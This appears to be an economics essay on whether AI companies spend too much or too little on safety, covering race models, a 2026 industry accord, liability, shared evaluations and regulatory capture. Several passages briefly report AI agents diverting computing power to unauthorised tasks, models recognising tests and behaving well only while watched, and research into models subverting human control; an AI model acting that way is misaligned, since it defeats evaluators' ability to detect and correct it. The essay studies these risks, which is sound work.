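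In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) allow firms to pause and restart. Danger arises only when the leading firm's capability is above a safety threshold, which rises at a fixed rate whatever the firms do. At low levels of danger, racing is the only equilibrium (a situation in which neither firm would gain by changing its strategy alone) of the kind they study. At intermediate levels, the firms may race or keep pace with safety, and at high levels racing is no longer an equilibrium. Faster safety progress favours restraint, while secrecy makes it harder because a firm can build up a hidden lead before its rival responds.

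Competing firms can therefore restrain themselves, but only to protect their own profits, which are all they lose in a disaster in this model. Suppose profits grow by 10 percent a year when both firms race, and safety advances at half their top speed. If both firms start level with the safety threshold, they are better off racing than keeping pace with safety when the effective hazard is below 5 percent a year. Society would also lose lives in a disaster, so it would want the firms to slow down at a much lower hazard. Even if the firms cooperated perfectly, they could still go too fast.

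### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and give oversight to an independent board committee. The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", while Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

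According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies have since agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to hold their first board reviews by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

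Gan applies the race model to the accord and concludes that it will not slow the labs down, because it doesn't limit their speed and each lab still gains as much as before from going faster. A voluntary promise by one lab would not help much either. If one of the three cut its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals would cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent, and this reduction would be about a quarter of what the rule achieves when it binds all three.

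The accord could do more in Fudenberg and Koh's models, where what firms know about each other affects whether they stop. An auditor who told rivals that a lab had really paused, or was hiding a stronger model, would speed up detection. But the accord does not require companies to publish audit results, so rivals may learn nothing from them.

Whether more auditing makes people better off also depends on what it replaces. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents divert computing power to unauthorised tasks, which raises the risk of an economy-wide loss. Each investor takes that risk as given, so investors can build too much AI capacity. If every firm spends more on verification and keeps the same capacity, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable. This partly offsets the reduction in diversion, and people do not necessarily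 gain. People can be better off if every firm moves a little money from new capacity to verification, so Pinter's result concerns the misallocation of spending.

### What would reverse the prediction?

The prediction that labs go too fast depends on the assumption that AI becomes safer with time. If safety knowledge did not grow during the takeoff period, delay in Gan's model would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, so neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down.

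This prediction also depends on labs keeping their discoveries private. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, because each lab's research would move all of them forward together. Gan finds that labs would then choose the pace a common rule would set, even without one. Real releases are late and incomplete, so they would achieve only part of this effect. Foreign rivals could also read them.

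The size of the danger matters most. For an 18-month takeoff to suit society, a month of delay would have to cost about 8.3 percent of everything a catastrophe would destroy. If each person's remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption, the value Jones uses, that is 15 years of consumption per month of delay, which is hard to believe. The break-even cost falls to about three years of consumption if the full-speed risk is 25 percent, and to about six weeks if it is 1 percent. A month of delay could cost six weeks of consumption if AI would more than double living standards, and then an 18-month takeoff could be slower than society would want.

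Private rewards for caution could also lead models to predict too much safety, because competition and liability sometimes make safety spending worth more to a firm than to society.

### Going too fast and researching too little

Even if labs go too fast, they may not be spending too little on safety research. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, developers trade safety directly for speed, and in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, the two draw on the same resources, so too much speed means too little safety. In Gan's model, computing power can also serve customers, and labs do not choose their safety share. If they could, they would move computing power from customers to safety research, because serving customers earns them nothing there. The result that labs race too fast therefore cannot show that they underfund safety research.

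Society could also correct either problem without correcting the other. In the earlier model of how labs divide their computing power, Gan finds that shifting more of it from serving customers to safety research, with most of the increase early on, lowers the risk from 75 to 51 percent without changing when new capabilities arrive.

The better argument that companies underfund safety research is that rivals can use the results without paying for them, and that companies don't bear the harm that falls on outsiders. This argument applies mainly to knowledge that rivals can use, and only to what companies spend. Donors and governments can make up some of the difference.

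How much safety research is worth doing depends on the pace of development. When the labs in Gan's model race, raising the safety share from 5 to 25 percent reduces risk by 21.4 percentage points. Under a common rule, the same increase reduces risk by only 1.7 points, and the labs would have to maintain it for years longer. So a share that is much too low during a race could be too high once every lab has slowed down.

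## Can competition or liability make firms overspend on safety?

A company overspends on safety when the last dollar it spends brings it a dollar of benefit but brings society less. This can happen if part of the company's benefit comes at another firm's expense. Nikita Tsoy models such a case in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. In the model, companies that build products on someone else's AI often spend too much on preventing accidents, while the AI's provider may spend too little.

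### Winning customers through fewer accidents

Tsoy gives the example of travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot lowers costs, but it sometimes gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation or brings a fine. One provider supplies the AI to m competing firms. It decides how much safety data to train the AI on, then bargains with each firm over a fee. Each firm then decides how much safety data of its own to add, and finally how much to sell. A firm's cost per sale is

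a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β,

where k is the firm's own safety data and n is the provider's. The second term is the cost of avoidable accidents. It starts at b and falls as data accumulates, faster when β is larger. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's general data suits each firm's work less well than the firm's own data does.

Suppose six agencies compete, and γ, which measures how alike their products are on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.8. One agency adds safety data that saves it $90 in accident costs at its current sales. Under Tsoy's equations, its profit before paying for the data rises by $130, which is the $90 it saves plus $40 it gains because its rivals cut back when they face a cheaper competitor. The five rivals lose $20 each, and customers gain $75 from lower prices. The agency would therefore pay up to $130 for data that is worth only $105 to all the agencies and customers combined.

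The rivals' $100 loss is business stealing. The agency ignores both this loss and the customers' gain, and the loss is larger here, so the agency's incentive to buy safety data is 1.24 times as strong as it should be. If β is 0.5 and the provider contributes little, the agency's safety level is about 15 percent too high.

Firms exceed the level that is best for the market when

γ²(m − 1) + γ > 2.

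| Competing firms | Firms overspend if γ is above |
|---|---|
| 2 | never |
| 3 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.30 |

Two firms never overspend because γ is always below 1. If only two agencies competed in the example, each would choose a safety level about 8 percent too low. The six agencies in the example each choose a level about a third lower than two would, but that level is 15 percent too high. With more rivals, each agency makes fewer sales, so its safety data can prevent fewer accidents. The right level of safety therefore falls as rivals are added, and it falls faster than the level the agencies choose.

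The waste in this example is small because, near the optimum, an extra dollar of spending still prevents almost a dollar of harm. A safety level 15 percent too high raises the combined cost of accidents and safety data by about half a percent. The incentive in this model is less than twice as strong as it should be, no matter how many firms compete.

### Why the provider may spend too little

The provider in Tsoy's model pays nothing when an accident happens. It invests in safety because a safer AI model is worth more to the agencies, so it can charge them a higher fee. If bargaining splits the gain equally, the provider receives half of what its safety data is worth to the agencies when it charges a flat subscription fee, but only about 35 percent when it charges for each unit of text processed. The per-unit fee yields less because it raises an agency's cost per sale and weakens it against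 its rivals.

As long as the agencies also buy data, the provider's low spending does not make their chatbots less safe. The agencies make up the difference, but they do it six times over, when the provider could have improved the model once for all of them. When ρ is 0.5 and the fee is flat, the provider collects only a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the market. The market then has too much safety (overinvestment) and pays too much for it (misallocation).

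If the provider invests so much that the agencies add nothing, its own incentive determines how safe the chatbots are. When the gain is split equally and fees are flat, that incentive is 62 percent as strong as it should be, and safety is about 17 percent too low. The provider would overspend only if it kept more than 81 percent of the gain, and it never overspends when it charges by use. A provider has more reason to invest when its data helps more firms, so the largest AI developers are more likely to invest this much.

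A regulator who wanted safer chatbots could therefore do better by regulating the provider of the underlying model. A strict standard for finished chatbots would make the agencies overspend even more. A moderate standard for the model always helps while the agencies are buying data, because it replaces some of their spending with less expensive work by the provider.

Moving part of the existing liability from the agencies to the provider doesn't change the safety level, because the provider passes it back through higher fees. Adding new liability to the existing liability raises safety if data can prevent most accidents. Otherwise it mainly lowers profits and sales, which can reduce safety spending.

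### Harm to customers

Tsoy's main measure of welfare adds profits to the benefits customers get from the product but leaves out the harm accidents do to customers, which an appendix adds. If safety data can prevent all of this harm, the six agencies stop overspending once an accident costs customers more than 28 percent of what it costs the agency, not counting any loss that the agency's fines already cover. When an accident costs customers as much as it costs the firm, firms never overspend, regardless of how many compete or how similar their products are.

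Bad advice about a booking would probably exceed the 28 percent threshold, since a customer could lose the price of a holiday. Firms are more likely to overspend on preventing accidents that embarrass them without hurting anyone much, such as a rude reply that spreads on social media. Harm that no amount of data can prevent lowers the right level of safety, because safer firms sell more.

Tsoy also considers only everyday errors that decline smoothly as safety data grows, so the model cannot show that companies spend too much on preventing catastrophes. Tsoy further assumes that extra safety data never makes the product less useful, which rules out overcautious refusals.

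### Safety for the undecided customer

A company without competitors can also choose too much safety. In 1975, the economist Michael Spence argued that a monopolist can learn from prices how much quality is worth to customers who are close to leaving, but not to committed ones. Ellison (2022) puts this into equations in *Monopoly*, a set of MIT teaching slides. For a given number of customers, the company improves quality until the cost of a further improvement equals its value to the marginal customer, who is only just willing to buy. A social planner would instead use the average value to all customers.

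Suppose a safeguard for a chatbot costs $2 per customer. Undecided customers value it at $3, but the average customer values it at $1. The company can add the safeguard, raise its price by $3 and keep the undecided customers. Committed customers stay too, because they valued the chatbot at well above the old price. The company gains $1 per customer, but society loses $1 per customer because the safeguard costs more than it is worth on average. If undecided customers valued the safeguard at $1 and the average customer valued it at $3, the company would leave it out even though it would be worth more to society than it costs.

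Whether a company errs towards too much or too little safety therefore depends on which customers are undecided. Hospitals that avoid AI because they fear accidents would push it towards too much, while casual users who barely think about accidents would push it towards too little. In an experiment in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), people bid for a label that guaranteed their data would not leak. Those who used personalised AI bid more than those who did not, although theory predicted the reverse. If the non-users are the undecided customers, a company that chose its level of protection to suit them would provide too little.

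The same experiment also suggests how a company could overspend on safety. AI users bid more for the label than it was worth to them in theory, so a company could profit from protection that cost more than the losses it prevented. But few real safeguards can guarantee that no leak will happen, so customers may pay less for them than for the label.

A chatbot company's undecided customers may be people who already use a rival. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), 85.7 percent of respondents used ChatGPT and 77.4 percent used Gemini, so most must have used both. Respondents also chose between hypothetical plans that differed in price, whether staff read conversations, and whether the company used them to train its AI. Researchers could use choices like these to test whether people who switch easily value privacy more than the average user does.

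Companies already seem to set at least one trait, flattery, close to the level users want, though that level may not be good for them. Consistent with this, participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found a more flattering chatbot slightly less useful than the standard one and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it for a future task.

Companies can also sell several versions of a product, such as the premium and basic software that Dall'Ara and Sartori (2026) mention. This lets cautious customers pay for extra safeguards without imposing them on everyone. But a company may then make the basic version worse than it needs to be so that more people buy the premium one. *Competitive Provision of Digital Goods* (2018) finds this in a model of a monopolist that can degrade its product at no cost, and the monopolist also provides too little quality overall. If safeguards work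 like other features, the basic version would have too little safety.

### Spending to look trustworthy

Customers can't easily see how safe an AI system is, so a careful company may spend money to prove it is careful. The spending is convincing only if a careless company would not copy it. Suppose customers will pay a total of $100 million more to a company they believe is careful, and each safeguard costs a careful company $1 million and a careless one $2 million. The careful company needs 50 safeguards to make copying unprofitable. If those safeguards prevent only $20 million of harm, they cost $30 million more than the harm they prevent, which is a waste unless knowing whom to trust is worth at least that much to society.

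CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes four kinds of costly signal in AI. Two of them can cost an honest company very little. One is a public commitment, which mainly hurts a company that breaks it, and the other is an investment that can pay for itself over time, such as making AI models easier to interpret. The remaining two are large upfront investments, such as testing facilities, and continuing costs, such as regular verification. These use up resources even if the company keeps its word, so they are more likely to lead to overspending.

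Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview could be an example of costly signalling. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic published a 244-page report on the model in April 2026 but did not intend to release it to the public. Instead, it gave selected partners access so they could improve their defences before attackers had similar tools. Giving up sales is an expensive way to look responsible, and an analysis from Fudan University argues that Anthropic's safety narrative strengthens its market position. But the danger of cyberattacks could justify the decision on its own, so a benefit to Anthropic's reputation does not show that the company was too cautious.

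As more companies copy such a signal, customers also learn less from it about which company is most careful. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) describes a TIME article on how leading companies increasingly restrict access to their most capable models.

There is also evidence that the market rewards caution too little to cause much overspending. TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026) reports that Anthropic loosened its commitments in February, citing competition and the lack of federal regulation. If looking careful had been profitable enough, competition would have been a reason to keep them. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that having safety teams or testing models for weaknesses doesn't let companies charge more. It cites a survey of 56 people in venture capital, in which 73 percent agreed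 that companies with more responsible AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 14 percent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Most would therefore struggle to tell which companies deserve investment.

When buyers and investors can't judge safety directly, companies have a reason to spend on whatever is easiest to show. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) warns that most signs of trustworthiness, such as expert testimony and scores on particular tests, can be present without actual trustworthiness. A company could therefore spend too much on improving its test scores and too little on making its systems safe.

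### When the legal standard is unclear

Under a negligence rule, a company pays for an accident only if it took less care than the law requires. If the company knows the required level and courts set it correctly, it takes exactly that much care. Calfee and Craswell show in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985) that a company unsure of the standard may take too much care or too little. They developed the analysis in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986).

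Shavell illustrates this with an example in which an accident costs 100 and moderate care is best for society. Suppose a court would always find a company negligent if it took no care, half the time if it took moderate care, and a tenth of the time if it took high care. The last column of the table shows a different court, whose decisions depend much less on care. It would find the company negligent 40, 35 and 30 percent of the time at those three levels of care.

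| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Total cost to society | Company's expected cost | Company's expected cost if care matters little in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 13 | 8 | 6.5 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 14 | 6.8 | 8.4 |

The company chooses high care when this makes a court much less likely to make it pay for an accident, even though the extra care is not worth its cost to society. When care has little effect on the court's decision, the company takes no care, because it will probably avoid paying anyway.

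Calfee and Craswell express the balance between these two effects in a formula. Let x be the level of risk a company chooses, L(x) the expected harm and F(x) the chance that a court would consider that risk negligent. At the socially best level of risk, x*, the company has a reason to be even more careful if

F′(x*)L(x*) > [1 − F(x*)]L′(x*).

A company takes too much care when what it saves by becoming less likely to lose in court exceeds the part of the extra harm from a riskier choice that it expects not to pay for. Courts can therefore cause too much care even if they are as likely to be too lenient as too strict. Companies that dislike risk have a further reason to be too careful.

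The incentive to be too careful arises because a company that narrowly fails the standard pays for all the harm from an accident. One remedy is to make it pay only for the harm beyond what a careful company would have caused, so that narrowly passing would save it almost nothing. But a court often can't tell whether a particular accident would have happened anyway. Another remedy is to lower damages. If the court's standard is typically within a factor of 1.5 of the right level of risk, in either direction, and harm is proportional to risk, cutting damages by about a third would restore the right incentive.

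Proposals for AI liability often have this all-or-nothing form. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes proposals under which judges and juries would decide how much care developers must take to prevent misuse by customers. A developer that met the standard would owe nothing. The standard remains unclear. *Operational Agency* (2026) still proposes ways to define a "reasonable AI developer", and *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that the duty of care varies between jurisdictions and that the EU abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025. That paper also cites an older case in which the court could compare the price of a radio receiver with the value of cargo lost for lack of one, but few AI safeguards allow such a simple comparison.

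Juries may add to the pressure on companies to overspend on safety. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) cites earlier research in which jurors held corporations to a higher standard than individuals. If jurors often find an AI company negligent even when it has taken the right amount of care, the company has more reason to take too much. The same research found that jurors were also suspicious of injured people, which may partly offset this effect.

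A company can also avoid liability by not offering a product. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) discusses a rule that would hold AI agents built for a particular field to a higher standard than general-purpose agents. It warns that companies such as OpenAI and Google might respond by not building specialised agents. People would then lose useful products.

Unclear standards may change the level of care only slightly. Baker and Raskolnikov argue in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that when uncertainty rises a little, a company already at its best level of care gains almost nothing by adjusting it. The greater risk of punishment costs it much more. This helps explain why large companies sometimes accept stricter rules in exchange for clear ones. It also means a company's complaints about unclear rules are not evidence that it is spending too much on safety. Defensive medicine,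 in which doctors order unnecessary tests because they fear lawsuits, is a better-studied example of the effect.

For catastrophic risks, unclear standards are more likely to cause too little care than too much. If harm is proportional to risk and courts are as likely to be too strict as too lenient by any given factor, Calfee and Craswell's formula predicts too much care only when the typical error is smaller than a factor of about 2.2. Courts might be that accurate about common accidents because they have many cases to compare. Estimates of catastrophic AI risk differ by factors of ten or more, so a little extra care would hardly change a developer's chance of losing in court. Limited liability further weakens the incentive to take care.

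## When is duplicated safety work wasteful?

When several companies pay for the same discovery, society bears the cost several times but needs the result only once. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models this as a race in which each firm invests once in research and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. A larger investment brings an earlier expected discovery. Each firm invests more than is best for society because it ignores how its investment reduces its rivals' chances of winning. If research has economies of scale at first, too many firms also enter.

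Suppose a discovery is worth $100 million, and any lab that spends $20 million has an independent 50 percent chance of making it. If several labs succeed, each is equally likely to win the $100 million.

| Labs | Chance that at least one succeeds | Gain to society after costs ($ million) | Each lab's expected prize ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30 | 50 |
| 2 | 75% | 35 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 27.5 | 29.2 |
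| 4 | 93.8% | 13.8 | 23.4 |
| 5 | 96.9% | −3.1 | 19.4 |

Society does best with two labs, but four enter. The fourth expects to win $23.4 million but adds only about $6 million of expected value, and the rest of its expected winnings comes at the expense of the other three labs, an effect economists call business stealing.

Safety research seldom offers such a prize. If the winner kept only a fifth of the discovery's value, a lone lab would expect to earn $10 million from spending $20 million, so no lab would try. More than two labs would enter only if the winner kept at least 69 percent of the value. Wasteful races are therefore more likely for safety tools that a company can patent or sell than for methods that anyone can copy.

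Other forces push research spending below its best level. In *Too Much of a Good Thing*, Jones and Williams (2000) weighed them against duplication in a model of economic growth. (Jones later estimated how much to spend on AI risk.) In the model, new ideas arrive at a rate proportional to R^λA^φ, where R is research spending and A is the stock of existing ideas. Duplication makes λ less than 1. If λ is 0.5, doubling research spending yields only 41 percent more new ideas, and an extra dollar yields half as many as the average dollar.

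Firms ignore this crowding and the profits that new products take from old ones. But later researchers build on each idea without paying for it, and customers keep part of its value. Jones and Williams found that, with realistic parameters, firms usually do too little research. The exceptions required both strong duplication and a high interest rate.

Their finding concerns commercial research, so it doesn't establish how much safety research is right, but it does show that total spending can be too low even when much of the work overlaps. The same formula gives a rough test for safety. A company that is small compared with the field and receives a share s of the benefit of its research does too much only if s is greater than λ. A company that bears a fifth of the harm (s = 0.2) would therefore do too much only if duplication were so severe that doubling research produced less than 15 percent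 more results.

### Repetition and redundancy

Safety work that looks duplicated can be worth paying for if it catches what the first effort missed. Suppose two evaluators each miss 20 percent of the dangerous flaws in an AI model. If their errors are independent, together they miss only 4 percent, but if they miss the same flaws, the total stays at 20 percent and the second evaluator adds nothing.

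Most pairs of evaluators fall in between. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the fraction of flaws that both miss is 0.04 + 0.16ρ. The table assumes a model with 50 dangerous flaws, of which the first evaluator finds 40.

| Correlation between errors | Flaws that both miss | Extra flaws the second evaluator finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 8 |
| 0.25 | 8% | 6 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 4 |
| 1 | 20% | 0 |

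If each missed flaw would cause $1 million of harm and the second evaluation costs $5 million, the second evaluation pays for itself only when the correlation is below about 0.38. After two independent evaluations, only two flaws would be left to find, so a third at the same price would be wasteful no matter how different its method was.

Repeating a test exactly still has some value when the first evaluator may have been careless or dishonest. A company that tests its own product has a reason to overlook bad results, so an outsider who runs the same test can make the company's findings more believable.

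Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin conclude in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987) that competition leads researchers to choose projects that are too similar. When one of two racing labs switches to a less common method, it raises the chance that at least one of them succeeds, but half of the gain goes to its rival, which now has to share the prize less often. They add that in basic research sometimes only one method is right, and nobody can identify it in advance. The failure of one method then makes the others more likely to work, so trying several is especially valuable.

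AI evaluators can easily share a blind spot. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only a model's final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the recent Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Three more evaluators testing the final version would have missed it too. A model that recognises tests and behaves well during them could also fool every evaluator who only watches its behaviour.

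Outsiders with better access can find problems that insiders miss. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Using a variety of methods matters more when nobody knows which is best. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control.

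### Do AI companies repeat each other's work?

There is little public evidence on this. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists avoiding redundant work as a benefit of sharing safety methods, but does not quantify it. Counting similar publications would understate the overlap, because companies rarely publish failed projects or internal tools. This applies to interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, and to red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

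Five companies waste money when they each design the same safety test. Each still has to test its own models, because a safe result for one model is weak evidence about another. Suppose a test costs $10 million to design and $1 million to run on one company's model. Five companies working separately would spend $55 million. Sharing one test would cost $15 million, but all five would then miss the same flaws. Designing two different tests and running both on every model would cost $30 million. If each test independently misses 20 percent of flaws, the two together would miss 4 percent, for little more than half of the $55 million.

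In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal tests on the other's models. This gave each model a second set of tests without either company having to design one. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model appeared seriously misaligned, but that OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than its o3 to help with misuse such as making drugs. The value of the exercise depends on how many of these failures OpenAI's own tests had missed. Felstead notes that the exercise was also limited to models that were already public.

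The Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, is a more permanent arrangement. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It supports independent research through a safety fund, and in March 2025 it announced an agreement to share information between companies. According to Felstead, very few details of how the agreement works are public, so outsiders can't tell how much duplication it prevents.

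Several companies can also use the same evaluator. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in one exercise. It examined whether AI agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start operating without human knowledge or permission. Using the same method for all four companies spreads the design cost and makes their results easier to compare. However, any danger that the method can't detect goes unnoticed at all four.

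### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic began hosting outside evaluators who work almost like employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving a METR team access to internal information that the company can't publish. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

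The four OpenAI pilots all concern alignment but approach it differently. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people from Apollo will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control and whether anyone would notice. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will study models' internal workings. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) for misbehaviour, including failures that existing tests may have missed. The number of missed failures it finds would directly measure what a second evaluator adds.

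Limits on access make these evaluations less useful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but argues that they give evaluators less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported in December that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to answer its main questions. An evaluator who sees only the evidence a company selects is likely to make the same mistakes as the company, so the evaluation finds less for nearly the same cost.

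Good evaluators are also scarce. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter, and says that these will require more evaluators. When evaluators are scarce, more is lost by repeating a test, because an expert who repeats one at one company can't use that time to look for new dangers at another. The shortage does not prove that society should spend more on evaluation.

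### Why companies don't share more

Companies fear that sharing will help their rivals. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) describes concern at AI companies that embedded evaluators could take secrets to competitors. One measure under discussion would stop these evaluators from working at more than one company at a time. This would protect secrets, but separate teams might then have to develop similar tools.

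Secrecy also limits what companies can learn from each other's evaluations. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

Some of this secrecy may be good for society. Details of how a company trains its models could help a less careful rival build dangerous systems sooner, and preventing that may justify some repeated work. The case for keeping safety tests secret is weaker, although developers could train their models to pass a published test without making them safer.

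Competition law is another obstacle. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that when companies agree to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, courts usually condemn the agreement without weighing its benefits. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

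Sharing a red-teaming method would probably fall under the rule of reason. Companies could face automatic condemnation if they agreed on a minimum price to pay for safety research or agreed to pause development together. Even a shared auditor could create legal risk if one company's failed test obliged its rivals to pause.

Uncertainty about antitrust law may deter companies from cooperating on safety even where a court would approve. Private plaintiffs can sue too, so reassurance from regulators would not remove the risk. In 2024, Anthropic asked for official guidance on what safety cooperation the law allows. An antitrust exemption would give companies more certainty, but it might also protect a cartel.

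Existing law has not prevented the simplest kinds of sharing. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models, and the Forum's members agreed to exchange information. The law is more likely to discourage deeper cooperation, such as pooling computing power or testing each other's unreleased models. Companies also have commercial reasons to avoid such cooperation, so changing the law might not reduce duplication much.

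### Too much research, or badly divided research?

Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz showed in *Industrial Structure and the Nature of Innovative Activity* (1980) that competing firms can spend too much on research in total while each learns too little. The same can happen in the earlier example, where five companies equally share all of a $100 billion expected loss, if research protects only the companies that have the results.

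| Arrangement | Total spending ($ billion) | Remaining expected loss ($ billion) | Total cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies keep results secret | 34.7 | 50 | 84.7 |
| Companies publish results but pay separately | 6.9 | 50 | 56.9 |
| Companies publish results and share the cost | 23 | 10 | 33 |

When the companies keep their results secret, they spend almost $12 billion more than under the best arrangement, yet the remaining loss is five times as large. Cutting their budgets would still be a mistake while the results stay secret, because each company's last dollar prevents a dollar of harm. If some of the harm fell on outsiders, that dollar would prevent more than a dollar of harm, and total spending would be too low even with the duplication.

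Publishing the results saves about $28 billion but, because of free riding, makes nobody safer unless the companies also share the cost.

Research spending can be badly divided even when the total is right. *On the Direction of Innovation* models researchers who choose between lines of research. Each ignores that joining a line reduces the expected rewards of those already in it, so too many crowd into "hot" lines, which may offer only small improvements. If this happens in AI safety, a funder who finds three nearly identical projects should first consider moving two of the grants to neglected problems. Duplication shows that total spending is too high only if no other safety work would prevent at least a dollar of harm for each dollar moved to it.

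## Do safety rules protect large AI companies from rivals?

A safety rule can reduce harm and still help the largest companies, because much of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on a company's size. Suppose a rule makes every AI developer spend $10 million a year on audits, documentation and incident reports. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales, but 20 percent for one with $50 million.

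### Why a company might want a costly rule

Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) how a company can profit from a burden that it also bears. A company that cuts prices to drive out rivals loses money at once and may never recover it. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, even if every rival stays in business, because rivals with higher costs sell less and charge more. In their model, a dominant company gains if the burden raises the price it can get for its current output by more than it raises its own average cost. The large company in the example would gain if its price could rise by more than 20 cents.

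A safety rule that imposes a fixed yearly cost benefits a large AI company only if the cost makes some rivals close, sell up or never start. A small company that stays in the market has no reason to raise its prices, because the cost doesn't depend on its sales. Costs that grow with sales, such as paying people to review an AI system's answers, do raise rivals' prices, but large companies also pay them in proportion to their sales.

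George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) explains why governments might adopt such rules. Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, and that established companies will ask for control over who may enter their market. If a rule earns five companies $100 million each and costs 100 million customers $5 each, the companies have good reason to lobby for it, while the customers may never hear about the rule. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator or rule ends up serving the industry it was supposed to control.

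Companies rarely win such rules alone. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle described two groups that supported bans on selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists wanted less drinking, and bootleggers wanted a day without legal competition. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the bans, which the bootleggers could not have done. In AI, an executive can belong to both groups, sincerely fearing the technology and also profiting from a rule that restricts it.

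### When lost competition outweighs the safety gain

Suppose 100 million people pay $200 a year for AI assistants that cost $100 each to provide. A safety rule prevents $600 million of harm a year and costs companies $100 million, for an apparent net gain of $500 million. But the rule also drives small companies out of the market, so the price rises to $220 and five million customers cancel.

The 95 million customers who stay pay $1.9 billion more, but that money goes to the companies, so it isn't a loss to society. Society loses $550 million because the five million who cancel valued the assistant at about $210 on average, $110 more than it cost to provide. The rule therefore leaves society $50 million worse off, although it prevents six times as much harm as it costs to follow. The surviving companies gain about $1.3 billion, so they would have a strong reason to support it.

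Now suppose that an exemption for small companies would keep them in the market, at the price of $60 million more harm.

| Who must follow the rule | Harm prevented ($ million) | Compliance cost ($ million) | Loss from weaker competition ($ million) | Net gain ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies only | 540 | 90 | 0 | 450 |
| All companies | 600 | 100 | 550 | −50 |

Extending the rule to small companies prevents $60 million of harm but costs $560 million, so the extension is excessive even though the rule for large companies is well worth having.

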